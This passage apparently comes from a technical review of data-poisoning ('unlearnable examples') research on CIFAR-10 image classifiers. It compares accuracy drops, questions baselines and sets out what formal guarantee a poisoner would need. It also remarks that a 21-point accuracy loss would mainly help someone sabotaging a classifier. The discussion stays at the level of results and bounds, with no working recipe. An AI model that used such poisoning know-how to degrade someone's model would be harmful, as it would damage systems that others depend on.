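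The experiment on mixtures is more impressive than the proof. Training on a clean half of CIFAR-10 gave 91.16% accuracy, and adding the perturbed half lowered it to 69.68%. When the second half had error-minimizing noise instead, accuracy was 92.51%. A loss of 21 points at a perturbation budget of 8/255 is far more than other methods have achieved at that budget with half or more of the images perturbed, so the result needs an independent replication. If it holds up, it will be useful mainly to people who want to sabotage a classifier.

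With every image perturbed, ordinary training gave 28.12% accuracy and adversarial training gave 74.5%. Zhang and colleagues compare the 74.5% with the accuracy of ordinary training on clean images, which was about 95%. A fairer baseline is the 80.59% that Liu and colleagues got from adversarial training on clean images at a radius of 8/255. The perturbation therefore probably accounts for only about 6 points of the roughly 20-point gap.

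### What each guarantee quantifies over

| | Randomized smoothing | Certified learnability | Bayes error |
|---|---|---|---|
| What may vary | Every perturbation of one image below the radius | Networks drawn at random around centres near one surrogate | All classifiers |
| What stays fixed | One trained classifier and its noise level | The surrogate, the noise level and the clean test set | The source of the perturbed images |
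| What the proof limits | Changes in the classifier's answer | Clean accuracy, for at least 90% of the draws | Nothing directly; it shows only that an estimated error on perturbed images doesn't fall |
| Main gap | Larger perturbations | Networks from actual training runs | Accuracy on clean images |

Tao and colleagues' bound for adversarial training also covers every perturbation within a radius, but it helps the trainer.

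The 2026 survey states what a poisoner would need instead. For a learning algorithm $\Gamma$ and an unlearnable dataset $D'$, clean accuracy should satisfy

$$\Pr\big[ A(\Gamma(D')) \le \tau \big] \ge 1 - \alpha$$

with small $\tau$ and $\alpha$, whichever algorithm the trainer chooses. The survey offers a new guarantee only for models that have gone through certified unlearning, a procedure that removes the influence of chosen data from a finished model. That requires the cooperation of whoever holds the model.

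Taken literally, the condition can't hold for every algorithm, because a trainer can download a network that already recognizes frogs and ignore $D'$. A provable claim would have to specify the allowed training procedures and outside data, and bound how much $D'$ adds to what the trainer could achieve without it.
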